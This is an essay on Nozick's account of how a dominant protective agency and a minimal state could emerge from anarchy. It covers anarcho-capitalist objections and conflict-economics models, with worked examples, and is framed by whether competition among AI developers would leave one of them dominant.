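# How a Dominant Protective Agency Could Emerge from Anarchy, and Whether AI Competition Would Produce One

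## The state of nature and the market for protection

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a society with no state, in which people buy protection from competing private firms. He thought the competition would not last. In each territory, one firm, or one group of firms under common rules, would end up protecting nearly everybody and gradually become a small state without anyone intending to found one. Nozick used this story to argue that if a state can grow out of anarchy without violating anyone's rights, anarchists are wrong to call every state inherently unjust. But the story is also a prediction about how a market behaves, and readers can accept or reject that prediction regardless of their view of the moral argument.

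The same question now comes up about artificial intelligence, because a few companies and state projects train the most capable models, and governments and firms have begun to rely on such models for security. If an advantage in AI is also an advantage in force, competition among developers might leave one of them dominant, as Nozick expected to happen among protection firms, or it might continue, as his opponents predicted.

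### Locke's state of nature

Nozick borrowed his starting point from the English philosopher John Locke. In Locke's state of nature, people have moral rights and may enforce them, but no state exists. A "law of nature" forbids everyone to harm others in their life, health, liberty or possessions. A victim may take compensation from the wrongdoer, and anyone may punish the wrongdoer in proportion to the offence.

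In the state of nature, the parties to a quarrel are also its judges and its police. Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1690) calls the enjoyment of rights in this condition "very uncertain", because most people do not observe fairness strictly. Locke also argued that a man unjust enough to injure his brother will hardly be just enough to condemn himself for it. His remedy was civil government, but he warned that absolute monarchs also judge their own cases, with a multitude at their command.

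Nozick put more emphasis on the mechanics of private enforcement. People who judge their own cases give themselves the benefit of the doubt and overrate the harm they have suffered, so they punish too hard or demand too much. Excessive punishment is itself a wrong, which the other side feels entitled to avenge, and a feud begins. Feuds have no reliable end. Even if one family says it has had enough, the other can relax only if it knows that the first no longer feels owed anything, and nobody in a state of nature has a good way to prove that or to bind himself to it. A person who is plainly in the right may also be too weak to enforce his rights.

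Locke went directly from these troubles to government. Nozick first asked what people could arrange for themselves by voluntary agreement, and only then what would remain for a state to fix and whether the state would be worse than the trouble. He also assumed a fairly benign anarchy, in which most people mostly behave as they should. Thomas Hobbes's state of nature is much grimmer, and many governments would look good beside it. But fairness would then require comparing it with the worst possible government, and Nozick thought anarchy would be the better of the two. In his view, a state would be justified if it improved on the best anarchy one could reasonably hope for, or if it grew out of that anarchy by permissible steps.

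### From helpful neighbours to firms

A person too weak to enforce his rights can ask others for help. They may help because they are public-spirited, because they like him, because he once helped them, or for money. If they do this regularly, they form a mutual-protection association, in which every member answers every other member's call.

Such a club works badly. Every member is always on call, even those who are busy or bad at fighting. Any member can summon the rest just by claiming that someone has wronged him, so the most quarrelsome and paranoid members can use the club as they like, and so can anyone who calls his own attack self-defence. Eventually two members will quarrel with each other and both call for the club's help.

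Nozick thought the easy policy of staying out of quarrels between members would backfire. Members would form factions, which might fight and break up the association. Aggressors would also have a reason to join as many associations as they could, because each membership would protect them from retaliation by another group. So the associations that survive will have some procedure for finding out which member is right. They will also need one for disputes with outsiders, if only to avoid being drawn into every quarrel a member starts.

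Protection then becomes specialised work. Members pay some people to do it, and entrepreneurs offer different levels of cover at different prices. The result is a protective agency, a firm or association that defends its clients' rights, judges their disputes and exacts compensation or punishment on their behalf. Nozick allowed that a client could hire these services separately, for instance by taking a dispute to a respected neutral judge, as some people take disputes to religious courts today. But he expected a single agency to provide them all, for reasons he called obvious and did not give. The reasons are not so obvious, because the writers he was answering mostly kept courts separate from police or left the matter to the market, and they relied mainly on courts shared by many agencies to keep the peace.

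An agency also has to control its own clients. If a client believes that a stranger stole his horse and takes a horse back, the stranger or the stranger's agency may retaliate. The client's agency then has to defend him in a fight it did not choose, over facts it never examined. Nozick therefore expected agencies to refuse protection against counter-retaliation unless they had approved the retaliation beforehand, though he noted that they might instead charge much more for a policy that included it. Similarly, a client who takes the law into his own hands against another client of the same agency loses his protection against that person's response. Clients keep the right to enforce their own claims, but using it becomes so dangerous that they almost stop doing so against each other, and in this limited way the agency already governs them.

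### The anarchists' market

Up to this point Nozick had little quarrel with the anarcho-capitalists, who hold that competing private firms should supply law and protection without a state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, he met the economist Murray Rothbard through a fellow graduate student at Princeton, and Rothbard's attack on the state gave him the problem he took up. Rothbard charged that even a minimal state taxes people who never agreed to pay and uses force to shut down or control rival protectors who have done nothing wrong. Nozick shared Rothbard's premises. Both held that people have rights against attack but no natural right to have others defend them, so anyone who wants protection generally has to buy it.

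Gustave de Molinari had already proposed a competitive market for security in *The Production of Security* (1849). He argued that free competition gives consumers the lowest price for every commodity, and that security is a commodity, so no government should have the right to stop another from competing with it. Before signing with a producer, a customer would check whether it was strong enough to protect him, whether it might commit the crimes it promised to prevent, and whether a rival offered better terms. He would then have to pay a regular premium, put up with some inconvenience to help the firm catch offenders, and submit to its penalties if he committed an offence himself.

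Molinari expected a producer's clients to cluster around its base, because police work is unprofitable where customers are few. He thought a single entrepreneur could be enough for a small district, and that customers' freedom to switch to a newcomer or a neighboring firm would deter that entrepreneur from abusing them. He also thought war between producers would be pointless, because customers would resist a would-be conqueror and call on other free customers for help.

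Parts of the essay do not fit well with this conclusion. Customers check a firm's strength first, which gives a stronger firm an advantage that a cheaper baker does not have. Molinari also wrote that hardly any commodity is as prone to monopoly as security, because the people who need it are weak and its suppliers are strong. He was explaining how existing governments began, but it is hard to see why the same reason would not apply once customers are free to choose. Rothbard's preface to *The Production of Security* records that the free-market economists of Paris objected at once, at an 1849 meeting on a book in which Molinari made his case. Charles Coquelin argued that competition in any field needs the supreme authority of the state above it, and Frédéric Bastiat argued that only a supreme power can guarantee justice. Rothbard dismissed both objections as bare assertion. Molinari, however,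 later retreated part of the way, to a single private protection company with a monopoly.

In *For a New Liberty* (1973), Rothbard described how private police and courts would work. He thought landowners or insurers would run the police, since an insurer that pays for burglaries has a reason to prevent them. Courts would also be private firms. In his example, Jones's court finds that Brown robbed him, and Brown's court clears Brown. The two courts would lose customers if they fought, so they turn to an appeals judge whom both accept. Any decision that two courts agree on is final. All the courts would pledge to follow one legal code that forbids aggression against persons and property. If a police company turned to extortion and became what Nozick called an outlaw agency, its victims would switch to other companies, which would join forces to suppress it.

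Rothbard saw no reason to assume that police work is a natural monopoly, a trade in which only one firm can survive in an area. He argued that several police companies could coexist, as insurance companies do. The comparison is weak on the point that mattered most to Nozick, because two insurers can both honour their policies, but two police companies that have promised to protect opposite sides of a dispute cannot both keep their promises unless they agree on a judge. Rothbard conceded that only a free market could show how many firms would survive.

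The American economist David Friedman went further and proposed a market for law itself. In *The Machinery of Freedom*, also first published in 1973, Friedman (1995) tells a story about a stolen television set. A camera shows Joe Bock carrying it out the door. The owner's agency, Tannahelp, warns Joe that six large men will come to collect it, and Joe answers that his own agency, Dawn Defense, has a contract to protect him. A fight would be expensive for both firms. They might have to pay higher wages for dangerous work and raise their prices, and they would then lose customers to a competitor. So they go to an arbitrator. Each pair of established agencies would agree in advance which court hears disputes between their customers.

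Because agencies choose the courts, they also choose the laws, and they can bargain over which laws apply. In Friedman's example, one agency's customers value a court that allows capital punishment at $20,000 a year, while another agency's customers value a court that rules it out at $40,000 a year. The agency whose customers oppose capital punishment pays the other $30,000 a year to accept a court that rules it out. It then raises its total fees by $35,000 and keeps $5,000. The other agency cuts its total fees by $25,000, which more than makes up for its customers' $20,000 loss, and also keeps $5,000. Under this system, a law remains in force if its supporters would pay more to keep it than its opponents would pay to remove it.

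Friedman guessed that the number of agencies in the area of the United States would be nearer 10,000 than 3. The number matters because, by his own account, two or three agencies might be able to conspire to become a government. He based his guess on the performance of existing police forces, which suggested to him that an agency protecting a million people would be far above the most efficient size. This is weak evidence, because town police forces are under a state's authority and do not need the strength to resist each other. An agency under anarchy may need that strength, and the size required to deter a rival could be much larger than the size at which it can catch burglars most cheaply.

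Nozick had drafted his chapters in 1971 and 1972. When Rothbard's and Friedman's books came out, he recommended both to his readers and said neither led him to revise his argument.

### What would make an agency a state

Even an agency that served nearly everyone in a territory would not yet be a state by Nozick's standard. He required a state to protect everyone in its territory and to have a monopoly over who may use force.

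No real state has a literal monopoly on force, since mafias also use force within its borders, and claiming a monopoly is not enough to make someone a government. Nozick therefore settled for a necessary condition, which is that a state announces that it will punish everyone it finds using force without its permission, as far as its means and other duties allow. A protective agency appears to make no such announcement. It claims no special authority over independents, the people or small agencies outside it that enforce rights by their own procedures. It also fails the other condition, that a state protect everyone in its territory, because it is a business that protects only people who pay and gives more protection to those who pay more.

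Nozick argues that a dominant protective agency would become a state by first gaining a monopoly on force and then extending protection to everyone in its territory. He calls the stage between these steps the ultraminimal state, which has the monopoly but still protects only those who pay.

| Stage | Who may use force | Who gets protection |
|---|---|---|
| Competing protective agencies | Any agency, and anyone acting alone | Each agency's paying clients |
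| Dominant protective agency | The same, but no rival in the territory can defeat this agency | Its paying clients, who are nearly everyone |
| Ultraminimal state | Only this body and those it permits, except in immediate self-defence | Only those who pay |
| Minimal state | As in the ultraminimal state | Everyone in the territory |

A dominant agency emerges as customers leave protectors that lose fights and join the one that wins. It becomes an ultraminimal state when it forbids independents from enforcing their rights against its clients by procedures it considers too risky. It becomes a minimal state when it compensates the independents disadvantaged by this ban, most naturally with free or discounted protection. A minimal state protects everyone and does nothing more, and Nozick argued that any larger state violates rights.

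The last move looks like taxing some people to protect others, and Nozick himself compared the minimal state to an ultraminimal state with tax-funded vouchers for protection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such language ill-chosen, because nobody has to subscribe to the minimal state, and the higher fees its clients pay fund a ban that exists for their own security. If that reading is right, Rothbard's complaint about taxation does not apply to Nozick's minimal state. His complaint about the suppression of honest rivals still applies, but only if the market first produces an agency strong enough to suppress them, which neither Rothbard nor Friedman expected.

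## How competition for clients produces one dominant agency

In about two pages of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick argues that the market would produce a dominant agency. He starts with a dispute between clients of two agencies. When both agencies reach the same verdict, they have little to fight about. But one agency may be protecting a client whom the other is trying to punish, and Nozick thought only three outcomes were worth considering. One agency may win every such fight, and the loser's clients then switch to the winner. Each agency may instead win the fights near its own base, so that a border forms between them. Or the two may be evenly matched and agree on a common court to avoid fighting over every case they judge differently.

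All three outcomes put nearly everyone in an area under one system for settling disputes. The simplest is the one in which a single agency always wins, because it comes about mostly through customers switching to the winner.

### Why the weaker product loses its value

Nozick believed that monopolies elsewhere depend on government help, so he had to explain why protection would be different. He first argued that the value of protection depends on how strong it is compared with other people's protection. Fifty guards who could easily hold off a neighbour's ten would be nearly useless if the neighbour had five hundred.

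Buyers judge protection by comparing agencies, but that alone would not create a monopoly. They also judge fast cars by comparison, and several firms still make them. Unlike car makers, protective agencies come into violent conflict with their competitors when they back opposite sides of a dispute, and two agencies cannot both sell protection that prevails over the other's.

Nozick's last premise is that the weaker policy loses value "disproportionately" as more people buy the stronger one. Each client who leaves the weaker agency takes his fees to its rival and becomes one more person from whom the weaker agency cannot reliably protect its remaining clients. Those clients then have more reason to leave, and the agency enters what Nozick called a "declining spiral".

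### An example with a hundred clients

Nozick gave no numbers, but a simple example shows how the spiral could work. Suppose two agencies divide 100 clients between them, and each client is equally likely to have a dispute with any other. Two clients of the same agency each have an even chance of winning a dispute between them. If they belong to different agencies, each client's chance of winning equals their agency's share of all clients.

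If clients are split 60 to 40 between the two agencies, about 60% of a larger-agency client's disputes are with fellow clients, and he wins half of those. The other 40% are with the rival's clients, and he wins 60% of those, so he wins 54% of his disputes overall. A client of the smaller agency wins half of the 40% of his disputes that are with fellow clients and 40% of the other 60%, or 44% overall.

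| Split of clients | Larger agency's clients win | Smaller agency's clients win | Gain from switching to the larger agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 50% | 50% | None |
| 60 to 40 | 54% | 44% | 10 points |
| 80 to 20 | 56% | 26% | 30 points |
| 90 to 10 | 54% | 14% | 40 points |

When the split of clients goes from 60–40 to 80–20, the win rate of the larger agency's clients rises by only two percentage points, while that of the smaller agency's clients falls by eighteen. The larger agency is now much more likely to beat its rival, but its clients meet the rival's clients less often. Most of their disputes are with each other, where they have no advantage. The smaller agency's clients face the larger agency in 80% of their disputes and lose four out of five of them. Every dispute has one winner and one loser, so a small gain for each of 80 people requires a large loss for each of 20.

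People therefore join the larger agency mainly to avoid being left in the smaller one. If everyone joins, they all win half their disputes, just as they did when the agencies were equal. A monopoly can form even if nobody wants one, because each client does better by switching and his own decision will hardly affect the outcome. A new agency would find the market very hard to enter, since with five clients out of a hundred it would win only about 7% of their disputes.

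The example assumes that strength grows with the number of clients. Nozick needed a similar assumption but did not defend it. It is plausible if fees pay for guards and weapons, but a small agency with better fighters could be stronger than a larger one. Size can also matter more or less than it does here, depending on the contest success function, the formula that converts each side's fighting effort into its chance of winning.

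People quarrel mostly with people they deal with, but the example also assumes that they quarrel at random. Suppose that, with clients split 80 to 20, the smaller agency's clients had nine out of ten of their disputes with each other. They would then win 47% of their disputes instead of 26%, and few would bother to leave. A small agency might survive for a long time by serving a village, a trade or a congregation whose members mostly deal with one another.

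### Scale, networks and strength

Writers on Nozick often conflate three causes when they explain the dominant agency by calling protection a natural monopoly. Only some of these causes could produce a monopoly peacefully.

Economies of scale exist when a larger firm can provide the same service at a lower cost per client. If that cost kept falling until one firm served the whole territory, that firm could undercut every rival without fighting any of them. Nozick listed economies of scale among the forces that lead to the state, but offered no evidence for them.

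*Optimal jurisdictions and the economic theory of the state* (Moss 1980) models an agency with *n* clients that gives each of them a level of security *x(n)*, which rises with *n*. The agency's total cost is *C(n)*, so each client pays *C(n)/n*. If this average cost keeps falling as the agency grows, the best size for an agency is one that serves the whole world. If it rises, growth stops once another client would raise the existing clients' fees by more than the added security is worth to them. A large agency can then offer better protection and still lose clients to a smaller one that charges less.

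But Moss's model omits the central point of Nozick's argument. In the model, a client's security depends only on the size of the client's own agency, while Nozick made it depend on the rival's size as well. In Nozick's market, a small agency can lose its clients because its rival has grown, even if its own costs and service stay the same, so the spiral can start without a fall in average costs.

Meehan (2017), in *Do Economies of Scale Exist in Private Protection?*, reasoned that if Nozick was right about economies of scale, private security firms should be larger and fewer where regulation is light. But Meehan cited recent evidence that firms become larger and fewer as regulation becomes stricter. This counts against large economies of scale in guarding property. However, these firms all work under a state that stops them from fighting each other, so the evidence cannot show what would happen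 if they had to defeat one another.

David Friedman later drew a similar distinction in a comment on a 2005 Econlib post by the economist Bryan Caplan. Caplan had argued that economies of scale in defence are now weak, and that states survive because they took over when markets were too small for more than one firm. Friedman replied that economies of scale probably extend to larger sizes in violent conflict than in enforcing rights, so the prospects for anarcho-capitalism depend on whether agencies mainly fight or enforce rights. His guess that the number of agencies would be nearer 10,000 than 3 therefore assumes that they would mainly enforce rights.

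In an essay for the fiftieth anniversary of Nozick's book, the philosopher Eric Mack explains the dominant agency through network effects, which make a service more valuable to each customer as others join. People who share an agency, or a confederation of agencies, can generally settle their disputes more cheaply and peacefully, so each new client makes that agency or confederation more attractive to the next. On this account, an agency could become dominant without coercing anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives much the same account of Nozick's argument, but qualifies the point about cheaper disputes with "presumably".

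This argument is reasonable, but Nozick gave a different one when he asked why protection would end in a near-monopoly. He wrote there about relative strength and violent conflict, and did not mention that disputes within an agency are cheaper to settle. Network effects also do not require a single firm. If two agencies agree on rules and judges, each can offer its clients cheap settlements with the other's clients. Competition would then probably produce one network, which might contain many firms, unless the largest agency refuses to connect with the rest.

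Differences in strength can leave only one agency in business, even if large agencies are no cheaper than small ones and no better at settling disputes among their own clients. But this happens only if agencies fight or clients believe they might, whereas economies of scale or network effects could create a monopoly without any threat of violence. Nozick relied mainly on relative strength, so his argument is most vulnerable to the objection that agencies would not fight.

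### Would the agencies fight?

In a chapter Mises Daily reprinted as *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*, Rothbard argued that the battles between agencies that Nozick describes contradict Nozick's own assumption that agencies act in good faith, since at least one side in any battle must be an aggressor. This objection is weak because two honest agencies can examine the same theft and reach different verdicts, and the mistaken one will not know it is wrong.

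His economic objection is better. He repeated that agencies would lose money and customers by fighting, and added that advance agreements on arbitrators would be a vital part of what they sold.

The example gives Rothbard some support. Suppose the agencies split the clients 80 to 20 and agree to use a neutral arbitrator who gives each side an even chance. The larger agency's clients then win 50% of their disputes, only six percentage points less than if the agencies fought, so even moderately expensive battles would make arbitration better for them. The agency's managers may still prefer to fight, because each victory also brings them new customers.

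A strong agency can also benefit from its strength without fighting. The smaller agency's clients, who would win only 26% of their disputes by force, have reason to accept an arbitrator who favors the larger agency, as long as they do better than that. Clients who notice the bias still have a reason to switch. If Rothbard is right, open war is less likely, but clients would still move to the larger agency unless the courts treat weak and strong agencies alike. Nozick expected evenly matched agencies to set up common courts, and the dispute about that case is whether the result still counts as competition.

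### Could cheaper or better agencies survive?

Nozick's argument largely leaves out price. A smaller agency could charge less, answer calls faster or treat its clients better, and some people would accept weaker protection in return. The discount they would want depends on how often they expect to have disputes and how much money is at stake. If a client has one dispute a year over $1,000, the larger agency's advantage is worth $100 a year to him at 60 to 40, $300 at 80 to 20 and $400 at 90 to 10. A well-run rival might afford the $100 discount, but the larger ones would be much harder because it would be spreading its fixed costs over fewer clients.

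This is the best answer to the objection, and it makes the first few defections very important. A small agency that offers clients as much value as its rival early on may never enter the spiral. Even later, it could keep clients who rarely quarrel or have little to lose.

Roy Childs, a libertarian writer who published his critique as *The Invisible Hand Strikes Back* (1977), thought that price would also undermine an agency that had already become dominant. According to a note in Sanders's *The Free Market Model Versus Government* (1977), he argued that its clients would move to firms that used the same procedures but did not have to pay to protect people outside the agency. Nozick's best reply is that only a dominant agency can promise its clients that nobody will use a procedure on them without its approval. A weaker firm could copy the agency's procedures but could not make that promise.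 How many clients would stay for this reason depends on how much they fear other people's procedures and how large the extra fee is.

### Why protection might differ from other industries

Rothbard also asked why protection should end up with one firm when similar trades have many. The United States had more than 23,000 professional arbitrators, tens of thousands of lawyers and judges, and many firms that supplied guards. He thought insurance was a more plausible natural monopoly, since a larger pool of customers tends to reduce premiums, yet many insurers compete. Mises Daily reports that Childs said lumping all protective services together as one monopoly made no more sense than lumping all food growers together.

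Nozick can easily explain why competition to sell food does not produce one dominant seller. A loaf of bread feeds its buyer equally well whatever his neighbours eat, and a baker does not have to defeat another baker to deliver it. The same is true of most insurance.

Lawyers are a harder case, because a lawyer's value does depend on how good the other side's lawyer is. Clients often want the stronger lawyer, yet no single firm has taken over the profession. This is probably because courts decide cases and the state enforces the results, so more clients don't make a law firm harder to defeat in the way that more soldiers make an army harder to defeat. Relative value is therefore not enough to produce the spiral. Winning clients must also make an agency stronger, and there must be no outside power able to enforce a decision against it.

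*Nozick and the Minimal State*, a Mises Wire article, raises the opposite problem. It asks why the process would stop before everyone had joined if clients flock to the winning agency. Nozick's later argument needs some independents, people outside the agency whom it can restrict and compensate. He mentioned people who would refuse to join, such as pacifists and members of religions that forbid buying protection. They could account for a few independents, but not the substantial number that the article claims he needs.

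### Could three agencies keep each other in check?

Sanders noticed that Nozick's three outcomes all seem to involve only two agencies. He imagined three agencies spread evenly over the same area, where A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A. No agency wins all its fights, and it is not clear that all three would accept one common court. Sanders concluded that a dominant agency could emerge from anarchy, but that Nozick had not shown that it must.

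If each of the three agencies has a third of the clients, every client wins half their disputes. Suppose A grows to 40%, and B and C fall to 30% each. C's clients then do best, winning 55% of their disputes, because they always beat A's clients. A's clients win 50% and B's win 45%. People would therefore move to C, and its growth would help B, whose clients always beat C's. Clients could keep moving around the three agencies in this way indefinitely.

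In an endnote, Nozick left it as an exercise for the reader to explain why one agency or a federation would still come to dominate if the agencies' victories formed such a circle. One answer is that if growth makes an agency stronger, an agency that grows large enough will eventually beat the rival that used to defeat it, which breaks the circle. Another is that any two of the agencies could merge. In any pair, one agency already beats the third, so the merged agency would win all its fights.

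These answers work only if size can overcome differences in skill and tactics, or if two agencies can agree to merge. If neither is true, Sanders's three agencies could remain rivals. He did not think this damaged Nozick's moral case, which requires only that a state could arise without violating anyone's rights. But it weakens the prediction that competition for clients would nearly always end with one agency.

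## What fighting between agencies leads to: one winner, a border or a standoff

In the example with a hundred clients, an agency's chance of winning a dispute equalled its share of the clients, but real fights need not work that way. Economists who model conflict vary how much a lead in force improves the chance of winning. They find that the same lead can produce one winner, a lasting rivalry, or protectors who live off the people they protect.

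### What a lead in force is worth

In the most common contest success function, if A has force *a* and B has force *b*, A's chance of winning is

*a^m* / (*a^m* + *b^m*)

The exponent *m*, the decisiveness of fighting, sets how much a small advantage in force raises the chance of winning. Only the ratio of forces matters, so 60 guards have the same chance against 40 as 600 have against 400.

| Decisiveness *m* | A's chance with 60 against 40 | A's chance with 80 against 20 |
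|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 67% |
| 1 | 60% | 80% |
| 2 | 69% | 94% |
| 5 | 88% | 99.9% |

Every fight is nearly a coin toss when *m* is close to zero, but the stronger side almost always wins when *m* is high. Nozick's case of an agency that wins every battle therefore requires either a high *m* or a very large lead. In *Anarchy*, the economist Stergios Skaperdas (2005) ties *m* to military technology. He suggests a higher value for the large armies and artillery of the Thirty Years' War than for the feudal levies of medieval Europe, and adds that such differences affect the size of political units.

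Decisiveness also changes how much a client gains by switching agencies. In the hundred-client example, the gain equals the larger agency's chance of beating its rival minus one half. At a 60–40 split, that is 5 percentage points if *m* is 0.5, 10 points if it is 1, and 19 points if it is 2. For a client with one $1,000 dispute a year, switching is worth about $50, $100 or $190, respectively. When *m* is low, clients still have a reason to leave the weaker agency, but it could keep them with a much smaller discount.

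### When armed rivalry lasts

In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1995) defined anarchy as a system in which participants can seize and defend resources without regulation from above. His examples include gang warfare in Prohibition-era Chicago and fights between miners and claim jumpers in the California gold rush. Each participant divides its effort between producing from the resources it holds and fighting to keep them or take more.

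This rivalry can last only if decisiveness is low enough that extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns, and if every contestant's income stays above the minimum it needs to survive. Otherwise anarchy may give way to a hierarchy, such as Nozick's dominant agency, or to what Hirshleifer called "amorphy", in which nobody holds territory and everyone consumes resources on the move, like fish in the open sea.

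*The stability of anarchy and breakdown of production* (Hausken, 2006) puts the breakdown in Hirshleifer's model at a decisiveness (*m*) above one. A simple calculation shows that the larger side's lead grows only above that value. Suppose A holds 60% of all resources and B holds 40%. Each spends the same fraction of its holdings on force, and after each round they divide everything according to their chances of winning. If *m* is 0.5, A's share falls to 55%, then 53%, then 51%, and the two end up equal. If *m* is 1, A stays at 60%. If *m* is 2, A's share rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%.

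Contestants in Hirshleifer's model lose only what their rivals take by force, whereas Nozick's agencies also lose clients who choose to leave. Those clients do better with the stronger agency whenever decisiveness (*m*) is above zero. A level of decisiveness that would preserve rivalry in Hirshleifer's model might therefore only slow the declining spiral of Nozick's weaker agencies, unless clients had some other reason to stay.

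Hausken reached the opposite result from Hirshleifer by treating each side as a group of individuals. A member benefits from his group's victory whether or not he fights, so he is tempted to leave the fighting to others. With this temptation in the model, rivalry remains stable even when *m* is well above one and incomes barely meet the minimum, although high decisiveness makes it easier to upset. The number of groups that can survive falls as decisiveness rises and grows as a given amount of fighting takes more resources. Hausken's version seems to fit a mutual-protection club, whose members fight for each other, better than a firm that can dismiss a guard who won't fight.

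### Why a costly war may still pay

Rothbard and Friedman expected agencies to avoid war because it costs too much. Models of a single encounter mostly support this view. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights* (Skaperdas 1992) found that two parties without property rights need not fight even if they meet only once, and that they can cooperate while one dominates the other. Skaperdas's 2005 chapter gives several reasons to settle: war destroys part of what the sides are fighting over, its outcome is a gamble that most people would pay to avoid, and it can leave the winner with more land than its people can work.

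But a settlement under anarchy still depends on each side's guns. Suppose two equal agencies compete for a prize of 100, with *m* at 1, and divide it according to their forces. Each has an incentive to spend 25 on guns to bargain for a larger share, so each gets half the prize and is left with 25. If they expected to fight a war that destroyed a fifth of the prize, each would spend only 20 on guns but expect to end up with 20. The standoff is therefore better than war for both, but they spend more on guns, and their combined spending equals half the prize. Both would do better under a bargaining rule that divided only the 80 that would survive a war according to force and split the other 20 equally. Each would then spend 20 on guns and keep 30.

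The stronger agency may also not be the more productive one. Skaperdas (1992) found that, other things being equal, a party has less power the more valuable its resources are, measured by what they can produce. He explains this in a later chapter as a choice between guns and butter. If A can produce twice as much butter as B from the same resources, A gives up twice as much butter for each gun. A then makes only about 71% as many guns as B, and at *m* = 1 it has a 41% chance of winning. Skaperdas warns against taking this literally, because the result does not hold in every model and because in practice the more productive side is sometimes also the more powerful. Still, the result weakens the assumption that the best-run protection firm would become dominant.

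Repeated dealings can make war more attractive, even though they are supposed to encourage cooperation. In Skaperdas's example, two states have 100 units of butter to divide in each of two periods, and each spends 20 per period on guns if they settle. Each then nets 30 per period. If they fight in the first period, after buying the same guns, the war destroys 20 units and each expects to net only 20. The winner then gets all 100 units in the second period and needs no guns, because the loser is gone. Each side has an even chance of winning, so it expects 50 in that period. If a unit in the second period is worth *d* units today, settlement is worth 30 + 30*d* to each side and war is worth 20 + 50*d*. Both are better off fighting whenever *d* is above one half.

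This is a serious problem for the claim that profit-seeking agencies would keep the peace, since a firm that plans to stay in business has reason to value the future. However, the result depends on the winner no longer needing guns. If the winner had to keep spending 20 to deter newcomers, its expected future income would be 40, and war would not be better than settlement for any *d* below one. The anarcho-capitalists' argument therefore requires new agencies to be a credible threat, which is doubtful if clients avoid small agencies because those agencies lose most of their disputes.

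### Protectors who prey on their clients

Rothbard also expected customers to leave an extortionate agency. *The market for protection and the origin of the state* (Konrad and Skaperdas, 2010) models the case in which they cannot. In the model, protectors compete for territory, and whoever takes a territory also gets the people living there.

The model starts with a population that divides into peasants and bandits. In the simplest version, each peasant spends half his time farming and half guarding his crop, and keeps half of what he grows. Half the population farms and the other half robs, so total output is a quarter of what it would be if everyone farmed in safety. Guarding crops together is more efficient than guarding them alone, so whoever organises protection creates a surplus.

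Konrad and Skaperdas first consider a single ruler who provides protection. If peasants can resist him as well as they resist bandits, and his fixed staff of enforcers is small, output is higher than under anarchy, but the ruler takes the gain. If they are less able to resist him, output can be lower than under anarchy. In their example, each peasant keeps about 15% of what he could have produced, compared with 25% under anarchy, and total output is lower than under anarchy if enforcers make up more than a sixth of the population. Boaz Moselle and Ben Polak likewise find in *A Model of a Predatory State* (2001) that such a state can leave people worse off than anarchy or organised banditry. A ruler's ability to protect people can itself make them poorer, because he also changes their taxes.

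The ruler's profits attract competitors. In the next version of the model, anyone can become a lord by hiring guards against bandits and warriors against other lords. New lords enter until another one would earn less than a peasant. Several lords then coexist, but competition leads them to hire more warriors rather than charge less for protection. They and their men absorb nearly everything that collective protection saves, and output falls almost to its level under anarchy.

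Peasants would do best if they governed themselves, but each member of a self-governing community is tempted to let the others do the guarding, so these communities stay small. In the worked example with competing lords, defending such a community takes so much effort that its members are worse off than a lord's peasants. Konrad and Skaperdas found no example in which self-government survived, but they do not rule out that it could under other assumptions.

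So this model predicts several predatory protectors, provided that people cannot leave, anyone can become a lord, and each additional warrior adds no more force than the last. The last assumption keeps *m* at or below one, which excludes the range where a lead keeps growing in Hirshleifer's model. When *m* is at or below one, higher decisiveness makes lords hire more warriors and fewer guards and reduces their profits. *Securing the Environment and Securing States* (2013) criticises the model's account of how production relates to protection, and lets returns to scale vary in both.

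Konrad and Skaperdas have a good reason to assume that people cannot leave, even though the assumption seems to rule out any comparison with Nozick's market. They point out that serfs could not leave their land and that free peasants had few other options. A lord's promise of lower tribute was also not credible unless the peasants were strong enough to hold him to it. A client of a protective agency is safer than these peasants only if his agency will let him go, or if another agency can protect him while he leaves. An agency strong enough to dominate a territory may be able to refuse to release him and to stop other agencies from protecting him.

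### Why one grand coalition is hard to form

Agencies could also end their rivalry by merging. Whether merging helps them depends partly on decisiveness (*m*). If three equal agencies fight separately over one prize, any two of them have a combined two-thirds chance of winning. If those two pool their forces, their chance is 59% when *m* is 0.5, still 67% when *m* is 1, and 80% when *m* is 2. This fits a 1998 paper by Skaperdas, which found that alliances form if pooling forces brings increasing returns. *Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict* (Smith, Skarbek and Wilson, 2009) summarises that finding.

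The allies then have to divide what they win, with no outside court to enforce their agreement. At *m* = 2, pooling raises their expected winnings from 67 to 80 out of 100, so a quarrel that wastes more than a sixth of those winnings leaves them worse off than if they hadn't pooled. According to Smith and colleagues, Joan Esteban and József Sákovics (2003) studied this problem and found that a grand coalition of all parties needs stricter conditions than earlier work had suggested, and that in their model the costs of conflict inside the group outweigh the benefits of cooperating with other groups.

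This makes it harder for agencies, including the rivals in Sanders's circle of three, to merge into a dominant one, and equally hard for weaker agencies to unite against a strong one. An agency that grows one client at a time avoids much of the problem, because a new client buys a policy and does not ask for a share of the profits.

### Where a border would settle

In Nozick's second outcome, a border forms between two agencies. Clients who live on the other agency's side either move closer to their own agency or switch to the other one. Each territory then has one dominant agency, and Nozick expected about as much conflict at the border as at a border between states.

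The economist Kenneth Boulding had described the mechanism in *Conflict and Defense* (1962). His loss-of-strength gradient is the rate at which a power's effective force falls with distance from its base. Guards who travel far arrive late and tired, need supplies, and know the area less well than the defenders.

Suppose agency A has a strength of 100 at its base, agency B has 60 at its own base 100 km away, and each loses 1 unit per kilometre. At a distance of *x* km from A, A's strength is 100 − *x* and B's is 60 − (100 − *x*). They are equal at 70 km, where both have 30, so the border lies 70 km from A and 30 km from B. B survives despite being weaker because A's strength falls to 0 at B's base, where B has 60.

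| Strength lost per km | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 | A's strength runs out 50 km from its base and B's 30 km from its own, leaving 20 km that neither controls |
| 1 | Border 70 km from A |
| 0.5 | Border 90 km from A |
| 0.4 | Border at B's base |
| 0.3 | A has 70 at B's base against B's 60, and B cannot survive |

B can survive only if the strength lost per kilometre is greater than the difference in strength divided by the distance between the bases, here 40 divided by 100. Two equally strong agencies would meet halfway, provided they lost strength with distance but still had some left when they got there. A weapon that worked equally well at any distance would remove the protection that distance gives B, which is a reason to doubt that borders between AI powers would be geographic.

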